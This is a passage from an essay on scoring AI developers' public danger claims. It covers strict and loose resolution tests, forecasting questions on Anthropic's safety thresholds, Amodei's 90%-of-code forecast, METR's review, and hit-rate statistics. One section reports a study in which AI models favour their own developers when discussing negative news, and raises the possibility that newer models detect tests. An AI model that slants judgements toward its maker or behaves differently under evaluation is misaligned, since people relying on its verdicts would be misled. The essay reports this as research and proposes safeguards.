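AdamK's question has no good answer once the criteria are public and people have bet on them. The compiler can avoid the problem by writing two tests on the day she makes the entry. The strict test requires everything the speaker's words claim, and the loose one describes the least that a fair-minded reader would accept as the claim coming true. In July 2023, a compiler might have written these two tests for the spoken testimony.

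| Part | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| Event | With its safeguards off, a model gives non-experts correct and complete answers on every step in a list that biosecurity experts fixed beforehand, in at least half of the trials | The same, for at least half of the steps |
| Deadline | The model exists by 25 July 2026, and the evidence is public by 25 January 2027 | The same |
| Source | Published results from two testers, at least one of them independent of the developer | Published results from one tester, who may be the developer |
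| Judge | Two people who didn't write the entry, and a third for ties | The same |
| If nobody publishes results | Not judged | Not judged |

A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" the capability would not meet either test, nor would a trial that a company mentions without publishing the results. If testers published results and every model they tried fell short, the claim would be false. Anyone who writes these tests today would have to label the entry backfilled.

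The two tests have to be nested, so that anything that passes the strict test also passes the loose one. Otherwise a claim could be true under the strict reading and false under the loose one. It also helps to use the same deadline for both. If the deadline and the event both differ, nobody can tell from a split verdict whether the danger was smaller than the speaker claimed or merely late.

Suppose a registry has judged 40 claims by both a strict and a loose test. Ten passed both, 8 passed only the loose one, and 22 passed neither, so the hit rate is 25% on the strict test and 45% on the loose one. People will quote whichever figure supports their view of whether developers exaggerate, but the registry has to publish both, and anyone can read the 8 claims that account for the difference. With only one test, the compiler's choice of wording would have decided whether those 8 claims passed.

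A pair of tests also deals better with near misses. In the earlier example of a swarm of AI agents that causes $300 billion in damage without taking over the internet, Amodei's takeover claim would fail. Under a loose test written in September 2026, control of a few software providers on which most large companies depend might have counted. Because that test was written before the event, nobody could accuse the compiler of stretching the claim to fit it.

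The loose test is harder to write. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a post for Metaculus, Chevalier complains that precise forecasting questions tend to be either too narrow to be useful or too poorly specified to forecast. Metaculus proposed an index as a remedy, which combines the answers to many narrow questions into one weighted figure. An index might suit a claim such as "AI will destabilise society", but the compilers would also have to choose the weights, and two tests are probably enough for most claims.

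### Public Figure Predictions

Metaculus has tried something close to a registry. In December 2021, its *Trustworthy News Cause Update* introduced Public Figure Predictions, a project meant to hold influential people to account for what they predict. Each public figure had a page, and each prediction on it had a quotation and a link to the news story it came from. Users could report new predictions and attach Metaculus questions to them.

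Metaculus' *Public Figure Predictions* described the ideal question to attach to a prediction as one that would settle by exactly the prediction's criteria. Joe Biden had said that he planned to run for re-election, so the matching question was whether he would run. Users could add a question about whether he would win the Democratic nomination only as context, after the matching question existed. The rule is worth copying because it would have immediately exposed the change in Amodei's deadline.

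Readers could then compare the public figure's claim with the crowd's forecast. Elon Musk said that more than half of new vehicles would be electric within ten years, and at the end of 2021 Metaculus users expected 38%. Astral Codex Ten found this more civilised than accusing people of hype. A registry can use such comparisons to show how surprising a warning was when it was made. Suppose ten warnings come due, and the community forecasts from when they were made add up to 3, so the crowd expected about three to come true. If six do, the developers saw something the crowd missed. If the forecasts had added up to 6, the developers would only have been repeating what everyone already expected.

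To propose a new public figure on Metaculus, users had to supply a direct quotation, the name of the news source, a link, a date and at least one related question. Apart from the question, these are nearly the same fields a registry entry needs. But Metaculus created a page only after accepting three submissions about a person, so someone who had made one important prediction wouldn't get one. The early pages also reflected who makes forecasts, and many were about journalists at Vox's Future Perfect. Astral Codex Ten joked that they were the only famous people who regularly gave clear probabilities. The page for one of them, Metaculus' *Sigal Samuel*, had 12 questions, compared with 20 on Metaculus' *Joe Biden*.

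The project seems to be online but neglected. christian (2022), in *Public Figures*, opened a page for suggesting new figures in May 2022, and nobody edited its text after October 2023. In 2024 Metaculus rewrote its whole website and, as Chevalier reported, cut or simplified some less-used features. Metaculus' *Elon Musk* still had 31 questions in October 2024. In September 2025 Metaculus' *Sam Altman* had a one-line biography, no questions, and a start date of 1 January 1970, which computers tend to display when nobody has entered a date. The rewrite may have lost his questions, or nobody may have attached any. In November 2025 Metaculus still called the project "an experimental feature" and invited people to report predictions.

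The idea has partly moved elsewhere. In its review of 2024, Metaculus said it had supplied forecasts to Verity, a news site founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, for use when public figures made predictions. For a registry of danger claims, the old pages are mainly a warning about upkeep. A list that depends on volunteers to report each prediction will thin out when they lose interest, and later readers won't be able to tell whether few predictions were made that year or people had stopped recording them.

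### Questions that settle on announcements

Forecasters have also written questions about developers' safety thresholds and what companies do when they reach them. These questions are the closest existing tests of threshold claims, and most resolve based on what the company announces.

In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users in September 2023 whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 1 January 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and on 13 January 2025 the question was resolved as No for all three companies.

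The answer is clear, but it is about corporate behaviour. The companies may have found nothing dangerous, or they may have found something and added safeguards without pausing. One of them could also have paused a model without telling anybody. Since the question uses the word "because", the judge also has to know the company's reason. If the question had run two years longer, forecasters could have argued about whether OpenAI paused training in 2026 because of a dangerous capability or because of bad behaviour by agents that the company already knew were capable.

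A Manifold question asked whether Anthropic would "announce" by the end of 2025 that one of its systems was ASL-3. Its creator defined announcing as a public message that asserted this clearly, credibly and "without hedging". When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, he said he would settle the question as yes the next morning unless someone objected. Another user objected, quoting Anthropic's statement that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The creator agreed that this was a significant form of hedging and waited until Anthropic made a final determination.

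He was right to listen, and his words "without hedging" settled the argument, but his solution was not in the rules. Anthropic's policy didn't oblige it to make a final determination, so one might never have come, and under his own rules the question would resolve to No on 1 January 2026. He had also copied his definition of ASL-3 from the 2023 policy, and after the term changed its meaning in 2024, Anthropic had little reason to say that a system "is ASL-3". He could have avoided the argument with two tests, a loose one that activating the protections would pass and a strict one that only an unhedged finding about the model would pass.

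Anthropic's terms caused more trouble for questions about ASL-4. The creator of Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* had to quote Anthropic's description of the level as "not yet defined". Nine people bet on the question and put the chance at 6%. A later Manifold question, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, was copied from Metaculus and settles according to Anthropic's own reports. By then the best available guide to ASL-4 was three thresholds in the October 2024 policy. One was substantial help to a state weapons programme, and the other two concerned AI that does AI research. The later question's creator noted that one of the research thresholds might not require ASL-4 protections by itself.

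Since Anthropic changed its use of ASL numbers again in February 2026, a model could cross all three of the old thresholds without the company ever reporting that it had reached ASL-4. The company had changed the name of what the forecasters were predicting, though they had made no mistake about AI. According to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post on the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. The people who make the danger claims therefore also control the scale others use to measure those claims.

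Only five people had bet on the ASL-4 date, and their odds were inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would reach the level before the first half of 2028 and a 48% chance that it would do so before the second half. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens before the earlier date also happens before the later one. In a busy market, someone would have profited by correcting the error. Traders have little reason to correct a long-running play-money question, because they have to tie up their stakes for years to win a small amount.

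FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, has a version of the question that doesn't depend on the old name. Its *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* resolves to yes if, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic formally states that a model has crossed any of its next thresholds (for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack or automated AI research) or activates equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch's machine-written forecast is 78%.

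The rewording adds a requirement that Anthropic's policy lacks. FutureSearch reads the question as excluding Anthropic's announcement of 10 November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, because the company named no model. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet that threshold through its pace of progress alone. FutureSearch also warned that Anthropic might defeat the question by renaming its tiers again or by describing new safeguards as ordinary policy updates. A compiler can reduce this risk by writing out what the threshold means in the entry ("a model that substantially helps a state weapons programme") and adding the label only as a note.

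Questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, are at the far end. The term usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. In Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, ten traders gave each of four companies a 10% to 12% chance of officially claiming to have achieved AGI before 2027. The answer would be Yes for a company that made the claim falsely and No for one that built AGI but kept quiet.

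### Testing a forecast before its date

Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written for Redwood Research in late 2025, starts from Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast doesn't describe a harm, but Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI is about the same kind of system, so a registry will hold many claims that depend on the forecast.

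The first difficulty was the wording. In a blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI by then and attributed this to an essay by Amodei, but he had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt thought the first wording implied a probability above 50%, and the others perhaps above 25%. He assumed 50% for the sake of argument. A registry would record the three wordings separately, each with its own hedges, and wouldn't assume a probability for any of them.

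He then turned Amodei's description, an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, into three things that such a system should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now
- do nearly all the scientific research at a typical company or laboratory that a person could do remotely
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

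The forecast would be clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, but allowed six to be charitable. He also invited correction from anyone who thought he had misread the forecast. Compilers could do something similar by sending the speaker the proposed test before freezing an entry and asking whether it is fair. Either a reply or a refusal to reply would be valuable, as long as the speaker has no veto.

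To test Anthropic's forecast before 2027, Greenblatt worked out what should happen first if it was right. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI comparable to what Anthropic forecast arrives in September 2027, and estimated that the world was about four months behind it. Anthropic's forecast left roughly 17 months for what the scenario spread over about 27, so he shortened each stage to around 60% of its length. In the resulting timetable, AI would make engineers at AI companies 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and would do virtually all of the engineering by December. Greenblatt himself expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times at the end of 2026. The two forecasts differed enough by the middle of that year that one good measurement in June would have distinguished them.

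The milestones are his, not Anthropic's, so a miss in June would count against his reconstruction as well as the forecast. He conceded that outsiders would find the speed-up hard to measure. A hit wouldn't have settled much either, because he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and said he would raise it only to about 15% if the June milestone came true. The registry should keep interim milestones in a separate field, where they can show readers whether a claim is on course. They don't count in the hit rate, because the speaker never made them.

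### Questions written by machine

Writing two tests for hundreds of claims is a lot of work, and software can do some of it. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch gave their system 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents searched the web and wrote one to seven rough questions about each text, 14,073 in all. Other agents added precise criteria, and a further set checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent could settle it later. Keeping only the questions with top marks on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499. Several months later, three AI agents settled each question, with a fourth added for the 131 on which they disagreed.

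The estimated cancellation rate for the questions was about 4%, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. This is weak evidence that the system does better than Metaculus, because the estimate rests on three cancellations in a sample of 100, and its margin of error runs from 1% to just over 8%. The system settled about 95% of questions correctly. In a separate check, human forecasters rejected 8% of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

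The filter is the greater concern for a registry. The system discarded nearly nine out of ten of the questions it drafted, which is fine for testing forecasters, where any good question will do. But a registry that kept only the warnings a machine could turn into perfect questions would lose the vague ones, and speakers who hedge would disappear from the record. Claims that fail the filter have to stay in the registry, listed as unscorable.

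It is safer to have the software draft a strict and a loose test for every claim that meets the inclusion rule, and let the compiler correct them. The software can also look for flaws in a test by proposing outcomes that would pass it but that no sensible reader would accept, or outcomes that would fail it but that any sensible reader would accept. People should still settle the questions. On one question about a government web page, a weaker model checked only the current page and its "last updated" date. A stronger one sometimes looked up the archived copies from the right months, and sometimes recognised that it couldn't verify the answer. Even the expert who checked the sample took 13 minutes per question on average, so 300 claims with two tests each would take about 130 hours.

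### What the platforms can add

Forecasting platforms do several things that a registry's compilers would struggle to do alone. They publish a question's criteria before the outcome is known, and strangers criticize those criteria, as AdamK did. They also record what people expected on each date. On Metaculus, at least, someone other than the question's author judges the outcome.

Their collections of questions, however, are a poor place to look for claims, because users post questions on warnings that interest them and nobody records the ones they passed over. The collections therefore have the same selection bias as a list compiled from memory. The threshold questions also concentrate on Anthropic, perhaps because its numbered levels made convenient titles.

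Criteria on Manifold also change after people have bet. Three weeks before Claude Opus 4 came out, the creator of the question about the first ASL-3 system added a rule that Anthropic must claim to have passed its weapons threshold before its AI research or software engineering ones. The creator of a set of questions about 2026 decided in May that if xAI merged with SpaceX, a share sale by SpaceX would count as one by xAI. Both changes are reasonable and carry dates, but a registry that relied on the live page would judge claims by criteria that could still change.

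The compilers should write and freeze their own tests first, then post each one on Metaculus as a question with the same wording, linked to the entry. They should save the community forecast and the number of forecasters on the day the question opens and again on the day before the deadline. They should also set a minimum number of forecasters in advance, perhaps 30. If fewer take part, they print the forecast but leave it out of any comparison between developers and the crowd. If Metaculus users find a flaw in the wording during the first week, the compilers can write a replacement entry while the outcome is still open. If Metaculus later settles the question differently from the registry's own judges, the entry should include both verdicts and the reasons for each.

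## Judging outcomes and reporting the record

Each entry already names two judges to apply its frozen test, neither of whom wrote the entry, and a third to break ties. The procedure has to give the first two the same evidence and keep them from influencing each other.

### From deadline to verdict

When the evidence deadline passes, a researcher who is not one of the judges gathers the evidence. He starts with the sources named in the entry, then works through a list that the compilers fixed for the whole registry. The list might include system cards, risk reports, the publications of government AI institutes and outside evaluators, court judgments and scientific journals. For every claim, he searches all of these sources and notes where he found nothing. Without a list, he would probably stop at the first article that agreed with his guess. Anything he finds elsewhere goes into a separate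 file, along with whatever the speaker sends in. The judges may read that file but may not base a verdict on it. If it would have changed their verdict, they add a note saying so.

Each judge reads the test before the evidence, writes a verdict with a short reason, and hands it in before seeing the other's. The compilers publish both verdicts and reasons so that readers can see how often the judges disagreed. If the judges differ on 2 of 21 claims, the tests were probably clear, but if they differ on 8, the hit rate depends heavily on who the third judge is.

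The judges choose from six statuses.

| Status | When it applies | Effect on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| True | The claim passed the strict test by its deadline | A hit |
| Partly true | It passed only the loose test | A miss on the strict rate, a hit on the loose one |
| False | It failed both tests, on evidence good enough to tell | A miss |
| Not yet due | The deadline for the event or for the evidence is still ahead | Left out |
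| Cannot be settled | The evidence is missing, or the claim's condition never came about | Left out, but counted |
| Possibly prevented | The harm didn't happen, and precautions may be the reason | Left out, with a second rate that counts it as false |

"Possibly prevented" is the easiest status to abuse, since anyone whose warning fails can say that people listened. The judges should require a precaution that somebody took after the warning and before the deadline, a record that the warning or the danger it described was the reason, and some grounds for thinking the precaution was strong enough to work. Suppose nobody without training breaks into a hospital network by the end of 2028. The claim would qualify if a hospital association had published a new security programme that cited the Larkmoor post, and hospitals had adopted it. The claim would be judged false if a few hospitals had only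 bought new software.

The status mostly suits claims about events. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may well prevent an attack, but the model still has the ability to help with one, so a claim about what AI can do is no less true.

### Ninety per cent of which code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for the 90 percent forecast was September 2025, but he had not said whose code he meant.

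People who heard the claim that week thought it was about the whole industry. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as 90% of "all the code produced". Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed and expected 20% to 30%.

By September, AI was writing far less than 90% of the industry's code. For a column titled *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*, reporters at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the forecast. Claude answered "Grade: F" and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production.

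Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to his own company. In September he said that "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code was written by Claude. In October he told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly".

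Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked this using his words, other public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It concluded that AI wrote around 90% of the merged code (code added to a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the whole company. If the count included anything useful, such as single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but that is hard to measure.

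| What "the code" could mean | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code that anyone generates | About 40%, by Claude's estimate | False |
| All code that goes into production | 20–25%, by Claude's estimate | False |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50%, by Redwood's estimate | False |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | Nearer 90% than 50% | Cannot be settled |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | True |

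Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The forecast is still false on that reading, because its deadline had passed eight months before May and Anthropic would presumably have said 90% if it could. Redwood had guessed in October 2025 that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. May 2026 was the fourteenth month, so even that guess may have been slightly early.

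A compiler writing the entry in March 2025 would have had only the forecaster's words, their context and that week's reactions. She would probably have set the strict test at 90% of the merged code in a broad sample of companies, and might have set the loose test at 90% at any one large software company, including Anthropic. The forecast fails both. She would not have thought of a test based on "some teams", because he never mentioned teams. A company with hundreds of teams can nearly always find a few that fit, and that reading became attractive only after the others had failed.

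Redwood read the forecast carefully, but did so after the deadline. It counted code from work that employees do or might have done, left out code that AI produces as part of training other AI, and chose the charitable interpretation, which covers only Anthropic. It conceded that judging the forecast against all professional software engineering would also be reasonable and would make the forecast look substantially worse. Redwood also read Amodei as about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months, though he gave no probability.

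It is also unclear how AI's share of the code relates to the amount of work programmers do. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and pointed out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. If Claude wrote 80% of that larger total, the remaining 20% would still be about 1.6 times what the staff used to merge. AI can therefore write most of a company's code without its staff writing any less.

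Amodei's forecast is a danger claim only if the registry's rules treat job losses as a serious harm. He mentioned no harm in the forecast itself. He went on to say that programmers would at first become more productive, but that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", which is a warning about jobs but has no date. A registry limited to catastrophes would leave out the whole passage, including one of the best-known failed forecasts by any developer. Compilers have to decide in the inclusion rule whether job losses count, because everyone now knows that including this forecast would lower the hit rate.

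### The biology warning

In 2023 Amodei warned the Senate that AI could supply the missing pieces of a biological attack within two to three years, a period that ended on 25 July 2026. Under the tests sketched earlier, evidence can appear until 25 January 2027, so in December 2026 the warning's status is "not yet due". The entry would be backfilled in any case. Two pieces of evidence already conflict.

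In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported a randomised trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Together the tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the work. On the main measure, 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, but there was no sign of a large one.

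When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as quoted in Obsolete.

Neither the trial nor Anthropic's decision settles the claim. The trial used models from mid-2025, the start of the period Amodei described, and by his figures the power of AI systems was growing at least sixfold a year. It also measured what people managed to do with their hands. That bears on the spoken version of his claim, in which AI would enable many more people to carry out attacks, but much less on the written version, which is about whether AI has the knowledge. Anthropic's decision showed only that the company couldn't rule the danger out, and Kaplan's "might" is no stronger.

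A compiler who used ASL-3 protections as the test would mark the warning true, while one who asked whether AI had improved novices' results in a randomised trial would mark it false, though both tests sound fair. The two tests suggested earlier need a different kind of published trial. If none appears by late January, the warning's status will become "cannot be settled".

### Who supplies the evidence

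The companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has had perhaps the best outside view of one of these companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models, according to NDTV. Anthropic invited METR to examine how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI doing the research. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

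METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, so an outsider with only public data would have had to use 1.7.

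The public can check very little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement still let METR disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on them, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also said that Anthropic had refused a few of its data requests and that "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal", as quoted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, that publishing what drives the speed-up would hand other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

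His reason is plausible but also convenient for a company about to sell shares. Some evidence suggests the redactions didn't silence criticism. METR wrote in its published review that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. In an earlier review, from May, METR found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which METR (2026) called a significant issue. Nobody outside the two organisations can say what else the full report contained.

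A test that relies on a measurement has to specify the index, the baseline period and the treatment of uncertainty. For example, the judges might have to use METR's review to settle whether Anthropic's progress had reached double its usual rate, the level in the company's threshold for AI research. An estimate of 1.9 would fail if the test required a best estimate of at least 2 on the benchmark index, but the claim would pass if the test required only that the 95% interval include 2. Even with a precise test, the review couldn't fully settle Anthropic's announcement of 10 November, because it rested partly on what the company expected from future models.

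The review may also matter for Amodei's warning about a swarm that takes over the internet. If no AI has that ability by September 2027, his supporters may say that the slowdown he called for prevented it. The judges would need evidence that development had slowed. METR's data end six weeks after his essay and show Anthropic speeding up, but six weeks is too soon for any slowdown to appear.

Opinions are weaker evidence than measurements, even when they come from a developer's own staff. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR experiment from spring 2025 in which 16 experienced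 programmers worked through 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the experiment still shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

With each verdict, judges should record any redactions and who supplied the evidence: the developer alone, an outsider working from the developer's data, an outsider running separate tests, or a public body such as a court. Outside evidence is uneven across developers. METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of a risk report by Google, Meta or xAI. Judges will find it easier to settle Anthropic's claims than its rivals' because Anthropic allowed outside review.

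### AI models as judges

Compilers with hundreds of claims to judge may want to use AI models. FutureSearch's system settled about 95% of its questions correctly, but most of those questions weren't about the companies that make the models doing the judging, so that accuracy may not carry over to a registry of AI developers' claims.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They preregistered their method, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. For each company, the researchers estimated how much more favourable its own models' answers about it were than those of other companies' models, after adjusting for how positive each model is in general and how bad each story is. A score of 0 means no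 favouritism, and a score of 1 would mean that a model always defended its own company and always condemned the others.

| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
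| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper can't say whether the four companies with clear favouritism intended it. Those companies' newest models showed the least favouritism, which could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models are better at detecting tests.

The models that did the scoring weren't told which company's model had written each answer, and they showed no favouritism. A compiler can do the same by removing company and product names from the claim and the evidence before a model sees them. This works less well for famous warnings, since a capable model will recognise Amodei's words without his name. The compiler can also give the model the same file twice, attributing the claim to a different developer each time, and discard its verdict if the answer changes.

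It is also hard to guess which verdict a model biased toward its developer would give. Marking a developer's warning true makes the company look far-sighted, but it may also make its product look dangerous. Claude gave a forecast by its maker's chief executive an F, which suggests that such bias doesn't always decide the verdict, though one answer proves little. The reporters had also described the forecast as covering "all code", so Claude graded that reading.

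AI models are better used to search the standing list of sources and to draft a verdict that the human judges see only after submitting their own. If the model's verdict differs from both judges' verdicts, the judges reread the evidence and record whether they changed their minds. The compilers record which model they used and the prompts they gave it, and they don't use a model to draft verdicts on claims by its own developer or a direct competitor. A registry that covers all the big developers will probably need an open model from a company outside the sampling frame to meet that last condition.

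### Claims that come true early

Judges can mark a claim true as soon as the event happens. They can mark it false only after the deadline, because until then the event could still happen. A registry that reports results as they come in will therefore overstate how often claims come true.

Suppose the registry holds 20 claims that something will happen by the end of 2027, and 4 of the events have happened by December 2026. The judges mark those 4 claims true and none false, because the deadline has not passed, so the hit rate is 4 out of 4, or 100%. It would also be 100% if only one event had happened. If 3 more events happen during 2027 and the other 13 do not, the final rate is 7 out of 20, or 35%.

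The problem persists after the first deadlines pass because developers keep making new claims. Suppose they make 20 claims every January, each with a three-year deadline. If 6 of every 20 come true, 2 in each of the three years, the correct hit rate is 30%.

| End of year | True so far | False so far | Hit rate shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 46% |
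| 10 | 54 | 112 | 33% |

Anyone who read these reports in order would conclude that the developers were getting steadily worse at predicting danger, although their accuracy never changed.

The remedy is to group claims by the year of their evidence deadline and publish no hit rate for a group until all its claims have come due. The judges still mark an early hit true on the day they confirm it, and readers can see it in the list, but it doesn't count toward a hit rate until the group's other claims have had time to fail.

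One drawback is that the first groups to finish will consist of warnings with short deadlines, which may be bolder than the rest or easier to make. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs won't count toward a hit rate until 2030 at the earliest. The compilers should print beside each rate how far ahead its claims were usually made (for example, "made a median of 11 months before their deadline") so that nobody applies a record of short-range warnings to long-range ones.

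### The published summary

Suppose that 40 prospective entries from the headline sources fell due by the end of 2028. The summary could read:

> Of 40 danger claims that fell due by 31 December 2028, 12 came true, 9 did not, and we could not settle 19. Of the 21 we settled, 57% came true (95% interval 37% to 76%). If we had settled all 40, the figure would have been between 30% and 78%.

The 57% is 12 out of 21. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus margin. It accounts for chance, assuming the 21 claims resemble a random draw from a larger set of similar claims. If five of them concern the same incident, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the real uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

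The outer limits allow for the 19 unsettled claims. The rate would be 30% (12 of 40) if all of them were false and 78% (31 of 40) if all were true. Both extremes are unlikely, but a narrower range requires an assumption about the unsettled claims, which the compilers should leave to the reader. Neither range accounts for claims the search missed, which need the separate estimates from overlapping searches.

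Two more figures belong directly below the summary. The first is the loose hit rate. Three of the 9 claims that failed the strict test passed the loose one and so are partly true, which makes the loose rate 15 out of 21, or 71%. The second is the strict hit rate if the judges counted the 4 possibly prevented claims, which are among the 19 unsettled ones, as false. That rate would be 12 out of 25, or 48%.

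Then come the breakdowns, with entries from outside the headline count in rows of their own.

| Group | Entries due | True | False | Unsettled | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline count** | 40 | 12 | 9 | 19 | 57% |
| Safety documents | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 | Too few |
| Company posts and testimony | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Too few |
| Signed essays | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Too few |
| Interviews | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Too few |
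| Larkmoor AI | 22 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 73% |
| Developer B | 13 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Too few |
| Developer C | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Too few |
| Developer D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Outside the headline count** | | | | | |
| Backfilled entries | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 69% |
| Staff posts and resignations | 12 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Too few |

The table shows a percentage only where the judges settled at least ten claims. Otherwise, Developer C's single failure would appear as a hit rate of 0%, and people would quote that figure. The table also includes the counts, so readers can calculate the omitted percentages themselves.

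Larkmoor's 73% may also reflect the kind of claim it makes more than its judgement, if most of its entries come from system cards, which describe tests the company has already run. The compilers should publish every entry with its labels as a spreadsheet, so that readers can compare Larkmoor's interviews with Developer B's, or drop any group they distrust. Readers can use the labels for the source of evidence in the same way. Suppose that 5 of the 12 true verdicts and 1 of the 9 false ones rest on data that a developer supplied and redacted. Without those 6, the hit rate is 7 out of 15, or 47%.
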